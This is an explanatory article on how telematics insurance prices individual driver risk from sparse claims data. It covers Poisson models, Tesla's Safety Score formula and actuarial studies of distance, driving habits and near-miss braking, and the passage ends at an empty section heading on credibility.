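# What telematics insurance learned about scoring individual risk from sparse crash data

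## Why can an insurer not judge a driver by crashes alone?

Telematics insurance, also called usage-based insurance, is motor insurance whose price depends partly on how the customer drives. In telematics, a plug-in device, a phone app or the car itself records data such as trips, speed and braking and sends it to an insurer or a data firm. Insurers turned to telematics because they want to charge each driver for that driver's own risk, but most drivers go many years without a crash from which to estimate it.

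### How insurers set a price

A motor premium starts from the expected cost of claims, which is claim frequency multiplied by severity. Frequency is the expected number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the cost per claim. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur. Motor insurers have traditionally measured it in insured years, so a policy cancelled after six months counts as half a year.

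IVASS's *Relazione sull’attività svolta dall’Istituto nell’anno 2024* (2025), the Italian insurance regulator's annual report, lists 33.5 million cars with liability cover, 1.8 million claims and an average cost of €4,962 per claim. That is about 0.054 claims per car per year, with an expected cost of about €267 per car. The average premium was €419, and the difference has to cover expenses, taxes and profit. For Ireland, the Central Bank of Ireland (2025) put the expected cost of claims in 2024 at €397 per policy, against an average premium of €623. Most Irish policies also cover the customer's own car, so the difference between the two countries doesn't show how well people drive.

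Actuaries usually model the number of claims as a Poisson count, the standard distribution for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If a driver's yearly rate is λ and the exposure is m years, then

P(k claims) = e^(−λm) (λm)^k / k!

The expected number of claims is λm, and the chance of no claim at all is e^(−λm).

An insurer does not try to estimate λ separately for every customer. It sorts customers by rating factors. NAIC's *Auto Insurance*, a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, lists age, location, gender, driving experience, claims history, credit history, vehicle type and miles driven, among others. Each level of each factor gets a multiplier, called a relativity, and the rate for a customer is a base value times the relevant relativities. The open actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), in a chapter by Joseph Kim, fits such a tariff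 to 7,483 policies from Singapore. The base value is 0.167 claims a year. The relativity for men is 1.173, for a car six to ten years old 0.553, and for a car owner aged 36 to 45 0.758. A man of 40 with a seven-year-old car then has an expected frequency of

0.167 × 1.173 × 0.553 × 0.758 = 0.082 claims a year.

The insurer fits the model as a regression on the logarithm of the rate, which turns the product into a sum, and adds the logarithm of exposure as a fixed term. Multiplying the factors assumes that they do not interact much, e.g. that an old car lowers the rate by the same proportion for young and old drivers. This assumption lets the insurer price groups for which it has hardly any data. In the textbook's example of a made-up insurer, one combination of vehicle type and age band has only 19.3 insured years and a single claim, a raw rate of 0.052 claims per insured year. The fitted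 rate is 0.072, because the estimate also uses data on the same vehicle type in other age bands and on the same age band in other vehicle types.

A tariff of this kind gives the average rate for a class, but people within a class still differ. Some rating factors are also weak indicators of what the insurer wants to know. In *Data Mining of Telematics Data*, Chan, Tseung and colleagues (2024) studied policy and tracking-device data from a European insurer's Romanian business. They found that a customer's declared region of residence is a poor guide to risk when the customer often drives elsewhere, sometimes in another country.

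Actual claim counts give some idea of how much drivers vary. *The partial damage loss cover ratemaking of the automobile insurance* (2017) reports the claims on 184,693 policies, which averaged 0.107 per policy. The last column below shows what a Poisson model would predict if every policy had that rate.

| Claims on the policy | Policies observed | Policies expected at one common rate |
|---|---|---|
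| 0 | 167,081 | 166,023 |
| 1 | 15,762 | 17,693 |
| 2 | 1,653 | 943 |
| 3 or more | 197 | 34 |

More policies have no claims, and far more have several, than a Poisson distribution with the same rate for every policy would predict. A mix of low-risk and high-risk policies would produce this pattern. Known factors explain part of it, since younger customers and newer cars had more claims, and the study concluded that the Poisson assumption was reasonable once the model included such factors. It is still unclear how much people in the same class differ. Because nine in ten policies have no claims, moderate differences between individuals are hard to detect from claim counts.

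### How little a clean record proves

If an average driver has 0.05 claims a year, close to the Italian figure, and a bad driver has 0.10, the chance of a year without a claim is 95% for the average driver (e^(−0.05)) and 90% for the bad one (e^(−0.10)). After ten years, 61% of average drivers (e^(−0.5)) and 37% of bad ones (e^(−1)) would still have a clean record.

Suppose one driver in five is of the bad kind. An insurer that knows nothing else about a customer would put the chance that they are a bad driver at 20%. After one year without a claim, that chance falls to 19%, and after ten it is still 13%.

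A claim is stronger evidence than a clean year, but it is still often misleading. Among 1,000 such customers, about 39 of the 800 average drivers and 19 of the 200 bad drivers will have at least one claim in a year. Two thirds of the people with a claim are therefore average drivers who had bad luck or were hit by someone else. An insurer that raised prices sharply after one claim would mostly be overcharging average drivers. Actuaries deal with this through a method called credibility, which gives limited weight to the individual's own record and the remaining weight to the group's average.

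Waiting longer doesn't help much. The average driver would be twenty times as likely as the bad one to have a clean record only after 60 years. By then the driver has aged, moved house and changed cars several times, so there is no longer a single crash rate to estimate.

The rule of three puts the same problem as a bound. If no event has occurred in n trials, or n years, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. It follows directly from the Poisson chance of zero. One looks for the rate λ at which a clean run of length n would have had only a 5% chance:

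e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Ten clean years put a 95% upper bound of 0.3 claims a year on a driver's rate, which is six times the average. If the driver's true rate were higher than that, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3, which would require an assumption about how rates vary among drivers, like the one-in-five above. An insurer would need 60 clean years to show, from the record alone and at the same confidence level, that a driver is no worse than average.

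All of this concerns claims of any size, most of which are not catastrophes. A driver's record holds the least information about severe crashes, which matter most. If one claim in fifty involved a severe injury, the average driver's rate of such claims would be 0.001 a year, and a driver would need 3,000 years without one to bring the upper bound on their own rate down to that average.

An insurer can still stay solvent. With 1.8 million claims in a year, chance alone would move the Italian total by only about 1,300 claims, less than a tenth of one percent. Insurers know the claim rate for the whole country very well, and the rates for large classes of drivers too. But they have too few claims to tell one 40-year-old man with a seven-year-old car from another.

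### What telematics records

*Telematics for Usage Based Insurance* (Raether, 2025) lists three ways insurers get driving data: connected vehicles, mobile apps and plug-in devices. The firm that first obtains the data may be the insurer, the carmaker or a specialist telematics company. The equipment determines what the insurer can see and whose driving it sees.

A device in the car, often called a black box, records the vehicle whenever it moves and can detect a crash. *Telematics in Insurance* (Qi, Woolway and colleagues, 2025), a review written from a motor insurer's standpoint, lists the device's cost and customers' reluctance to accept it as the main drawbacks. A phone is cheaper, and because it has an accelerometer and a gyroscope as well as satellite positioning, it can also detect when the driver is handling it. But a phone slides about and changes hands, and software has to work out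 which way it is pointing before its accelerometer readings can be interpreted. People without a modern phone, many of them elderly, cannot use this method at all.

In the Romanian data that Chan and colleagues used, more than 1,600 trackers each recorded the date, time, position, speed and device status every minute. They made an extra entry whenever the car accelerated, braked or cornered with a force above 0.5 G (half the acceleration of gravity), and logged events above 1.5 G separately. Some records arrived out of order, some placed the car at latitude and longitude zero, and a trip could end in a long spell of idling with no signal that the driver had switched off the engine. Someone who drives for an hour a day produces about 22,000 one-minute records a year, which at 0.05 claims a year is some 440,000 records for every claim. Chan and colleagues describe this mismatch between abundant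 telematics data and rare claims as one of the two main difficulties of the field.

### Paying by distance and paying by manner

The simplest use of the data is to measure exposure better. Under pay-as-you-drive insurance, the premium depends mainly on distance, because a parked car causes no crashes and one customer may drive 3,000 kilometres in a year while another drives 40,000. These policies usually charge in proportion to distance, but claims rise more slowly. In the Romanian portfolio, claims grew roughly with the square root of distance or driving time, so a customer who drives twice as far has about 1.4 times the expected claims. A flat price per kilometre therefore overcharges people who drive a lot.

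It is less clear why the curve bends. Chan and colleagues favour a learning effect, in which drivers react better as they gain experience, and they point out that severe harsh events also become less frequent per hour as driving time builds up. Qi and colleagues also mention learning, but add that people with high mileage may do a larger share of their driving on motorways, which are safer. In that case the curve would bend even if nobody's driving had improved. The distinction hardly matters for setting this year's price, but it does for predicting what will happen when a particular person starts to drive more.

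Pay-how-you-drive insurance prices the manner of driving. The insurer looks at speed, harsh braking and acceleration, cornering and the time of day, and charges lower premiums to drivers it judges to be safer. A variant called manage-how-you-drive also gives drivers feedback, sometimes while they are driving. Qi and colleagues cite China Pacific Property Insurance, which fits insured trucks with driver-monitoring and driver-assistance systems to prevent crashes as well as price their risk. An insurer that charges by distance needs only a reliable odometer reading, but to charge by manner of driving it needs a theory of which habits lead to claims, and errors in that theory make premiums inaccurate.

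### The size of the market

Italy adopted black boxes early. At the end of 2013, 6% of insured Italian cars carried one, the highest share in Europe, compared with less than 1% in the United Kingdom, according to FIRSTonline's *Rc auto, il mistero della scatola nera*. The Italian insurers' association, which supplied the figures, expected the share to reach 15 to 17% by 2017. It rose above that range but has since fallen. IVASS (2022) reported black boxes on 21.5% of policies, down 1.6 points from a year earlier, and *Rca, rallenta l'aumento* (Musto, 2026), using the regulator's data, reports 17.7% at the end of 2025.

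The boxes are also unevenly spread. In the province of Caserta, near Naples, 59.5% of contracts include one. Italian insurers have valued black boxes for fighting fraud, because they help establish how a crash happened. The national share therefore probably overstates how many Italians pay according to a driving score.

Participation in usage-based car insurance is still rising in the United States. The market-research firm J.D. Power's *Usage-Based Auto Insurance Takes Center Stage as Satisfaction Flatlines* (2022) put it at 16% of customers, double the 2016 level. J.D. Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) put it at 20% of all customers and 30% of recent shoppers. The 20% figure could be somewhat high for the country, because all 12,437 people in the later survey had asked a competing insurer for a quote in the previous six months, and people who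 never shop around may well be less inclined to accept a tracker. CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, California was the only state that did not let insurers use telematics in setting rates, and its legislature was considering a bill to allow it for drivers who agree.

### The bet on frequent signals

Insurers that price policies by how people drive assume that frequent events carry information about rare ones. An event or habit used in place of the harm one wants to predict is called a surrogate signal. The most familiar is hard braking, which insurers often treat as a near-miss, an event that almost became a crash. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) describes research on this approach, including a model by Guillen and colleagues of how often near-misses occur, meant to capture indicators of risk from driving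 data.

Hard braking can distinguish drivers sooner than claims can because it happens far more often. Suppose the average driver brakes hard 50 times a year and the bad driver 100 times, again a ratio of two to one. If these counts follow a Poisson distribution, they will typically differ from their averages by about 7 and 10, so one year is enough to tell the two drivers apart with near certainty. The average driver would take 1,000 years to file 50 claims.

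Scoring drivers on how they drive works only if they differ in lasting ways, and there is fair evidence that they do. In *What can we learn from telematics car driving data*, Gao, Meng and Wüthrich (2022) trained a neural network that was rather successful at matching trips to drivers from driving style alone. But a style that identifies a person may not be dangerous, so the differences must also correspond to differences in claims, which is hard to establish because claims are rare. Qi and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that most used data from fewer than about 3,000 drivers. At 0.05 claims per driver per year, 3,000 drivers produce 150 claims in a year. A year of braking data can show how often a person brakes hard, but insurers still need claims data to learn how strongly hard braking is related to crashing.

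## What does a driving score measure, and how well does it predict claims?

A driving score combines several recorded habits into one number, using weights that an insurer or data firm has estimated from past crashes or claims. Tesla, which sells motor insurance in several US states, publishes its formula, so anyone can calculate how much a given habit lowers the score.

### Tesla's Safety Score

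Version 3.0 came out on 14 April 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla Safety Score v3.0 Is Live* (2026), a post by a car accessories seller. Tesla's *Safety Score* gives the formula, which has seven inputs. The definitions in the table are for version 2.2, from Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. Tesla's listed changes for version 3.0 concern which miles count and how much risk it assigns to each late-night hour, so the other definitions presumably still hold. The last two columns show how much one more percentage point of each input raises the predicted number of collisions.

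| Input | What the car measures | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Time spent slowing at more than 0.3 g (losing 6.7 mph in a second), as a percentage of time slowing at more than 0.1 g | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| Aggressive turning | Time with sideways acceleration above 0.4 g, as a percentage of time above 0.2 g | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe following | At 50 mph or more, time less than 1 second behind the vehicle ahead, as a percentage of time less than 3 seconds behind | 0.27% | 0.19% |
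| Excessive speeding | Percentage of driving time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than a nearby vehicle ahead | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Late-night driving | Percentage of driving time between 11 pm and 4 am, with later hours counting more | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Unbuckled driving | Percentage of time above 10 mph without the driver's seat belt | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Forced disengagement | Whether the car shut off its self-driving software after three warnings to an inattentive driver (yes or no) | 32% if yes | 18% if yes |

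The formula has the same shape as the tariff from Singapore, a base value times a series of multipliers. It predicts collisions per million miles:

PCF = 0.3278 × 1.2590^(hard braking) × 1.0078^(turning) × 1.0019^(following) × 1.1810^(disengagement) × 1.0301^(late night) × 1.0398^(speeding) × 1.0110^(unbuckled)

PCF stands for predicted collision frequency. Tesla then converts it into a score:

Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

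For a driver with no events, every exponent is zero, the PCF is 0.3278 and the score is 100. If the driver brakes hard for two of every 100 seconds of noticeable braking and has no other events, the hard-braking value is 2%, the PCF is 0.3278 × 1.2590² = 0.52, and the score falls to about 89.

Equivalently, the score is 100 − 18.8 × (R − 1), where R is the driver's predicted frequency divided by that of a driver with no events. A driver with R = 2 loses about 19 points, and the score reaches zero at R = 6.3. Because the inputs' effects on predicted frequency multiply, two bad habits together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A late-night value of 5% alone lowers the score by 3 points and a hard-braking value of 2% alone lowers it by 11, but a driver with both loses almost 16.

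Tesla's score measures hard braking as a share of braking time, so a driver who brakes twice as often, with the same mix of gentle and hard braking, gets the same value. Tesla averages the daily scores over up to 30 days, weighted by miles driven manually, so someone who drives 30,000 miles a year can score as well as someone who drives 3,000. The score therefore describes risk per mile, and an insurer would have to account for mileage separately. Tesla also excludes braking for a yellow light if the car detects the light. It gives miles driven by its self-driving software a score of 100 in a separate combined figure.

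The percentages in the table can mislead because some inputs vary much more than others. Version 2.2 capped hard braking at 5.2% and unsafe following at 63.2%. At those caps, hard braking multiplied the predicted frequency by 3.0 and unsafe following by 1.2. Late-night driving could multiply it by 1.6, unbuckled driving by 1.4 and speeding by 1.3. A low score in that version usually meant hard braking, perhaps with some night driving.

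### How the weights have moved

Tesla has changed the formula several times. An early version, fitted to 6 billion miles of driving, had no input for speeding, night driving or seat belts. Version 2.1 included all three, along with forward collision warnings, the alerts a car gives when it calculates that it may hit something ahead. Version 2.2 stopped counting those warnings. It also expanded the definition of speeding from only driving above 85 mph to include driving much faster than the vehicle ahead.

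Of all Tesla's inputs, forward collision warnings were the closest to what people ordinarily call a near-miss. They also had the largest possible effect in version 2.1, where a driver at the cap had 3.3 times the predicted collision frequency of a driver with no warnings. When Tesla removed them from the formula, the weight on hard braking rose from 18.3% per point to 23.6%. A plausible reason is that people who get many warnings also brake hard, so the weight on braking came to include part of the effect previously assigned to warnings. Weights in a score like this depend on what else is in the formula, and they don't estimate how many crashes a driver would avoid by changing one habit.

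Between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Tesla's score, the base value fell from 0.572 to 0.328 collisions per million miles. This alone changes nobody's score, because Tesla rescaled the conversion so that a driver with no events still gets 100. The changes in relative weights matter more. Speeding for 5% of driving time now lowers the score by 4.1 points, up from 2.8, while a forced disengagement lowers it by 3.4, down from 7.2. Hard braking of 2% deducts about the same as before, 11 points now compared with almost 12.

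The collisions that Tesla's score predicts appear to be much rarer than insurance claims. A driver who only just scores zero has a predicted collision frequency (PCF) of 2.07 per million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, that is 0.025 collisions a year, half the claim frequency of an average Italian car. Tesla is presumably counting only the more serious crashes. Even so, the 26.5 billion miles behind version 3.0 contained at least 8,700 collisions, if they were manual miles and the formula is about right. But Tesla publishes the weights without standard errors or results for drivers outside the fitted data. The evidence on how well driving data predict claims therefore has to come from actuarial studies, which have far fewer crashes.

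### Distance

*How much telematics information do insurers need for claim classification?* (Duval, Boucher and Pigeon, 2021) describes distance as probably the most useful telematics measure for setting prices. Insurers have long asked customers how far they drive, but the answers are inaccurate. In the paper's Ontario data, customers declared an average of 14,975 km a year but drove 16,374 km. The correlation between declared and actual distance was only 0.37, so the declarations were often wrong for individuals as well as too low on average.

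Boucher and various co-authors have studied for years why claims rise more slowly than distance, as they did in the Romanian portfolio. Their 2017 study compared different drivers with each other using generalized additive models, a kind of regression that lets the data determine the shape of a curve. They found that claims levelled off as distance rose, and suggested both learning and motorway driving as reasons.

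Boucher and Turcotte then followed the same drivers over several contracts. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *RM7 Ratemaking with Telematics Data* (2021), a set of conference slides, describes two ways of doing this. One gives each driver a fixed effect, a separate intercept that absorbs whatever is constant about that driver, and the other treats those differences as random. According to Duval and colleagues, Boucher and Turcotte rejected the learning effect because they found that claims rise roughly in a straight line with distance, and that the earlier curve came from differences between drivers that the model had not captured.

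Differences between drivers can produce the square-root pattern in the Romanian data even if each driver's expected claims rise in proportion to distance. Suppose a city driver covers 10,000 km a year with 5 claims per million km, and a motorway commuter covers 40,000 km with 2.5 claims per million km. Their expected claims are 0.05 and 0.10 a year, so the commuter drives four times as far but has only twice the claims. But if the city driver drove another 10,000 km a year in the same conditions, that driver's expected claims would double. Following the same people over time is a better test of what happens when someone starts to drive more, so the straight line is the better guide to that.

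### Habits, style and the gain over ordinary factors

Actuaries separate driving habits (how far, when and on which roads someone drives) from driving style (speed, braking, acceleration and cornering). *Unraveling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing* (Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens, 2017) studied habits, using black-box data on over 297 million kilometres driven by young Belgians with liability insurance between 2010 and 2014. The boxes divided each day's distance among four road types and five time slots but did not record braking or speeding.

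Shares of this kind always add up to one, so a driver cannot increase the share of motorway driving without reducing another share. The usual reading of a regression coefficient, as the effect of changing one variable while holding the rest fixed, therefore makes no sense. Verbelen and colleagues built models for such compositional data and compared traditional factors, telematics factors and combinations of both. Telematics improved the prediction of claim frequency and made gender redundant as a rating factor. The study had no data on driving style, so it cannot show whether habits or style matter more.

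From the Ontario data, Duval and colleagues took one full year of insurance for each of 29,799 vehicles, of which 5.3%, or about 1,580, had at least one claim. A plug-in device recorded the start, end, distance and maximum speed of each trip. Vehicles with a claim covered an average of 50.1 km a day, compared with 44.3 km for the rest. They made 4.8 trips a day instead of 4.3, and did 9.7% of their driving between 8 pm and midnight instead of 8.5%. Their highest speed in the year averaged 142 km/h, compared with 138 km/h. Their share of driving after midnight was 2.8%, compared with 2.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven of the 14 telematics measures differed significantly between the two groups, but the groups overlap almost entirely.

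A later study from the same group, *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (Duval, Boucher and Pigeon, 2023), measured the gain directly, using a Canadian insurer's data on 117,268 contracts, 49,671 vehicles and nearly 118 million trips. The group fitted its models on about four fifths of the vehicles and tested them on the other 9,671, whose contracts produced roughly 1,500 claims, judging by the paper's error figures. The main metric was Poisson deviance, which measures how far the actual claim counts lie from the predicted rates. The table shows how much each model reduced the deviance compared with predicting the same rate for every contract.

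| Model | Without telematics | With telematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Poisson regression | 5.23% | 5.68% |
| Poisson regression plus neural network | 5.53% | 5.78% |
| The same, also using the vehicle's past claims | 5.65% | 5.90% |

In ordinary regression, telematics improved the result by less than half a percentage point. The column without telematics already includes the actual distance driven, which an insurer would normally need telematics to know. Timing, trip patterns and maximum speed therefore added only this small gain once distance was known. A neural network achieved two thirds of that gain without them, by finding better combinations of the ordinary factors.

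These percentages are better than they look, because no model can come near 100%. Even an insurer that knew every driver's true claim rate could not predict who would be unlucky this year. The study also estimated how much the underlying rate still differs between vehicles with the same recorded factors. A rough calculation from that estimate suggests that knowing every rate perfectly would reduce the deviance by only about 10%. By the same calculation, telematics closed around a tenth of the remaining gap to that limit. In the version of the regression that uses past claims, adding telematics reduced the variance of the unexplained differences between vehicles from 0.287 to 0.256, or by 11%.

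Some telematics data replaces older factors. The weight on years since getting a licence fell by half once the regression included driving data, which suggests that this factor had partly been a proxy for how and when new drivers drive. Gender ranked 70th in importance in the best model, in line with the Belgian result. The five most important variables, including distance, still all came from the ordinary list. The best telematics variable was the share of trips on which the car exceeded 150 km/h.

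### Learning from the raw signal

The devices in the Canadian study did not record braking, and the researchers expected second-by-second data to do better. But with such data, someone has to decide what counts as harsh braking or as night. In 2017 Wüthrich proposed the speed-acceleration heatmap, which avoids the need to set such thresholds, and he and Gao went on to develop it. The heatmap is a grid of small speed and acceleration intervals, and each cell holds the share of time the driver spent in it. Someone who pulls away hard from traffic lights has higher values in the cells for low speed and strong acceleration. A neural network then condenses the grid into a few numbers, which go into the claims model alongside age and vehicle type.

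Guillen, Nielsen and Pérez-Marín (2021), in *Near-miss telematics in motor insurance*, report that Gao and colleagues concluded from this work that the best claim-frequency models need both the classical factors and the driving data. So the heatmaps add information but don't replace age, vehicle and region. They are also harder to explain to a customer than a rule such as Tesla's, because a driver can't easily set out to change a cell in a grid.

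*Dynamically updating motor insurance prices with telematics collected driving behavior data* (Antonio and Henckaerts, 2022) covers both driving habits and driving style. The study followed young liability customers for three years. It measured habits by distance driven on each road type and in each time slot, and style by counts of harsh acceleration, braking, cornering and sideways movement. It started from a price based on the claims history and declared characteristics of about 400,000 policyholders a year, then used the young drivers' telematics to update it. An insurer would face the same task, because it already has a tariff to correct. Young drivers are probably the most favourable case, though, because their claims histories are short and driving data can add more than it would for a customer of 50 with a long record.

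### When more driving data stop helping

Duval and colleagues found that insurers need to record only about three months or 4,000 km of driving, which are the same amount for the average vehicle in their data. They computed the telematics measures for the Ontario vehicles from longer and longer stretches of driving. For each length, they fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Using more than about three months or 4,000 km did not noticeably improve how well the model separated vehicles with and without a claim.

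The result means that the measures stabilize quickly, not that three months of driving reveal how risky a driver is. After 4,000 km the insurer knows fairly precisely what share of someone's driving happens in the evening. Another nine months would make that figure more precise, but it is not closely related to claims. Measures of rarer events, such as emergency braking, may well take longer to stabilize, and the Ontario devices did not record those events. The study aimed to reduce how much data insurers collect, because trip records are sensitive and costly to store, and the finding does support collecting less.

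A model's prediction for one person is imprecise even when its inputs are settled. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) fitted a Poisson model to a synthetic telematics dataset generated to resemble a real portfolio. For one customer who drove mostly in the evening rush hour and had at least one extreme acceleration and braking event, the model predicted a claim frequency of 22%, with an upper bound of 39% at 80% confidence. The study then searched for driving changes that would lower the prediction to below 20%. For two of the suggested changes, the upper bounds were still 35% and 24%. A customer who followed such advice could therefore get a lower price without the insurer being confident that the claim frequency had fallen below 20%.

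### Pricing each near-miss

Even large telematics samples may contain few claims. *Nightly Automobile Claims Prediction from Telematics-Derived Features* (2022) covered 3.35 million journeys by 5,649 customers of the US insurer CSAA but only 181 claims, about one for every 18,500 journeys. Guillen and colleagues had no claims, but their study is worth examining closely because it covers every step from recording near-misses to setting a customer's premium.

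The data covered 641 drivers whose cars carried a recording device at some time between mid-2016 and mid-2019, for a total of 7,570 vehicle-weeks, or about 12 weeks per driver on average. Each weekly record included the distance driven, the seconds of phone use while driving, and the number of acceleration and braking events at three levels of intensity (moderate, medium and dangerous). The device's manufacturer treated the exact definitions of these levels as proprietary.

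No driver reported a claim while under observation. The paper puts the expected number at about seven, based on a typical rate of 5% a year, which would make the chance of seeing none around one in a thousand. At the lower rate of 3.2% that it gives for these drivers' past at-fault claims, the expected number is between four and five, and the chance of none is still only about 1%. People may have driven more carefully because they knew about the device, as the paper suggests, or the sampling may have left out drivers with recent claims.

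With no claims to predict, Guillen and colleagues turned to the past. They took each driver's earlier at-fault claims, over an average of five and a half years, and asked whether they were related to the near-misses recorded later. The model is a Poisson regression:

expected claims = T × exp(β₀ + β₁ × engine capacity + α₁E₁ + α₂E₂ + …)

where T is the length of the claims record in weeks, each E is the number of events of one kind in a week, and each α is the weight on that kind of event. The past claims stand in for the driver's present risk.

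| Event | Coefficient | Change in claim frequency per weekly event |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, moderate | +0.027 | +3% |
| Braking, medium | −0.497 | −39% |
| Braking, dangerous | +0.098 | +10% |
| Acceleration, moderate | −0.083 | −8% |
| Acceleration, medium | +0.307 | +36% |
| Acceleration, dangerous | +0.010 | +1% (not significant) |

As braking intensity rises, the association with claims goes from positive to negative and back to positive. Guillen and colleagues take this to suggest that some near-misses are good, since a driver who brakes firmly when necessary may have quick reactions and avoid crashes that a driver with slower reactions would have. The idea is reasonable, and it is a problem for any score that counts every hard brake against the driver. But it doesn't explain why moderate braking is associated with more claims when medium braking is associated with far fewer. The size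 of the effect is also hard to believe. Taken literally, the model implies that a driver with five medium braking events a week has 92% fewer claims than one with none.

Another possible explanation is that the three braking counts overlap. People who brake hard often tend to record events at every intensity level, and when predictors are correlated, a regression on few claims can give one a large positive weight and another a large negative weight. When Guillen and colleagues kept only the most intense braking events, the coefficient was positive, at 0.069. The claims also came before the braking, so the data cannot show whether hard braking leads to claims. Someone who crashed three years ago may brake differently now because of it.

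### How much evidence is in 7,570 rows?

The study's p-values also overstate the evidence. Each driver had one claims record and several weeks of near-miss data, but the study copied the claims record into every week and treated the rows as independent. The table of averages implies about 580 claims across the rows, most of them copies. The 641 drivers probably had between 50 and 110 real claims, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses.

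Copying a record adds no information, but the formula for standard errors counts each row as new evidence, so the standard errors come out too small. The paper says instead that correlation within a vehicle makes them too large. If every driver had contributed the average 11.8 weeks, with the same counts each week, the correct standard errors would be √11.8, or about 3.4, times the printed ones. Engine capacity would still be clearly significant, medium braking would be borderline, and the other near-miss coefficients could easily be due to chance. In the real data, the counts vary from week to week, which makes the necessary correction smaller, but some drivers contributed many more weeks than others, which makes it larger.

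Guillen and colleagues added a panel model with fixed effects to deal with the repeated rows. It hardly changed the standard errors, and there is a good reason to doubt that it could have helped. A separate effect for each driver would add 640 parameters. One can recover the actual number from two measures of fit in the paper, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise parameters at different rates. With n rows and k parameters,

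BIC − AIC = k × (ln n − 2).

For the main model this gives k = 9, which is its number of coefficients. For the panel model the difference is 956.6, which gives k = 138. The extra effects are therefore not for individual drivers, and are probably for calendar weeks. Driver effects could not have worked anyway, because a driver's past claims are the same in every row. The effects would account for all the differences in claims and leave nothing for braking to explain.

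A better check uses one row per driver, with near-misses averaged over the distance driven. The study reports that this analysis led to similar conclusions, but it does not include the results. The paper also calls itself a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that past claims and present near-misses are related in some way, but weak evidence about which levels of braking are good or bad.

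### From coefficients to a weekly bill

To turn the model into prices, Guillen and colleagues multiplied the predicted frequency by an average claim cost of €3,250. For a driver whose car has a 1,769 cc engine, this gives a basic charge of €1.95 a week. Each braking event adds €0.75, each acceleration event €2.36 and each minute of phone use about €0.18. In one example week, the driver covers 260 km with six braking events, two acceleration events and a minute on the phone. The bill is

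1.95 + 6 × 0.75 + 2 × 2.36 + 0.18 = €11.35.

Another week, with 705 km, 19 braking events, four acceleration events and 21 minutes of phone use, costs €29.46. These are pure premiums, before the insurer's expenses and profit. An alternative scheme starts at €6.66 a week, takes off €5.65 if there are no events, and charges double for frequent ones. Over five weeks, the same driver would pay €53.61 under the simple scheme and €87.23 under the alternative.

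The bill charges the same for every braking event, although the regression gave medium braking a large negative weight. Multiplying the coefficient for dangerous braking (0.098) by the basic charge for a car with three times the average engine capacity (about €7.60) reproduces the €0.75. The same calculation with the coefficient for medium acceleration gives the €2.36. A single moderate braking event therefore raises this driver's bill by 38%, where the model implies 3%.

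Under these choices, the driver in the example would pay about €8 a week, or about €420 a year, with the sample's average numbers of events. At the sample's reported claim frequency and cost, expected claims come to only about €103 a year, so an insurer would have to scale the bill down considerably before using it. Guillen and colleagues present the figures as an illustration and leave the structure of the penalties to each insurer, but the example shows how easily a charge per event can look reasonable without matching the evidence behind it.

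It is also unclear how much a bill of this kind would improve on charging by distance. People who drive more record more near-misses, and Guillen and colleagues expect that near-misses would add little to a price that already included kilometres, though they say their data cannot test this. Other studies they review offer more evidence that driving style matters. Ma and co-authors found that hard braking, hard starts, speeding and mileage were all strongly correlated with accident rates, and Huang and Meng found that some kinds of near-miss were associated with more frequent claims among Chinese drivers.

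### Frequency without severity

Tesla's formula and the claims studies above all predict whether or how often something happens. None of them predicts severity, which insurers usually model separately. Guillen and colleagues had four classes of past claim, costing €500, €5,500, €30,000 and €100,000, but used the same average cost for everyone. A driver whose claims are mostly scrapes in car parks would therefore pay the same as one whose claims are mostly high-speed crashes, if they claim equally often.

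Verbelen and colleagues explain why researchers tend to leave severity out. Only customers who make a claim provide data on what claims cost, and in a typical portfolio about one in twenty do so each year. The cost of a bodily injury may take years to establish. Much of that cost is also outside the driver's control, since it can depend on who was in the other car, so rating factors predict claim size much less well than claim frequency. This gap may be tolerable for pricing, because small claims are numerous and make up a good part of the total cost. It is more serious for anyone who wants to know who will cause a death or severe injury.

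Research on this is at an early stage. *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* (2026) models the number of claims and their average cost together. It links them with a copula, a function that joins two probability distributions, because people who claim often may also have unusually cheap or expensive claims. The study used 100,000 records from the same synthetic dataset as *From Explaining to Enabling*. Synthetic data can help test whether a method works, but they can't reveal a link between driving and injury that their makers didn't build in or copy from real claims.

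Lee, Badescu and Lin (2026), in *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment*, also complain that telematics research concentrates on how often abnormal driving occurs. They use "severity" to mean how extreme the driving is, though, not what a crash costs. They compare two motorway trips by one driver, a normal trip and one on which the driver simulated drowsiness. The normal trip had more readings of unusually strong deceleration, 41 against 31, but seven of the drowsy trip's readings were in the most extreme band and none of the normal trip's were. A score that gives extra weight to very rare readings can therefore pick out the drowsy trip where a simple count would not. The full dataset has 40 trips by six drivers and no claims, so it can't show whether such extremes go with more crashes or with worse ones.

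## How much should the signals count for one driver?

After fitting a score, an insurer still has to decide how much to adjust one customer's price. A driver may brake hard 40 times in a year because of a dangerous habit, an awkward commute or chance, and even a dangerous habit may be only weakly related to claims. Actuaries handle this uncertainty with credibility theory, which they also apply to claims. The same mathematics limits how much near-miss data can contribute.

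### Credibility from claims alone

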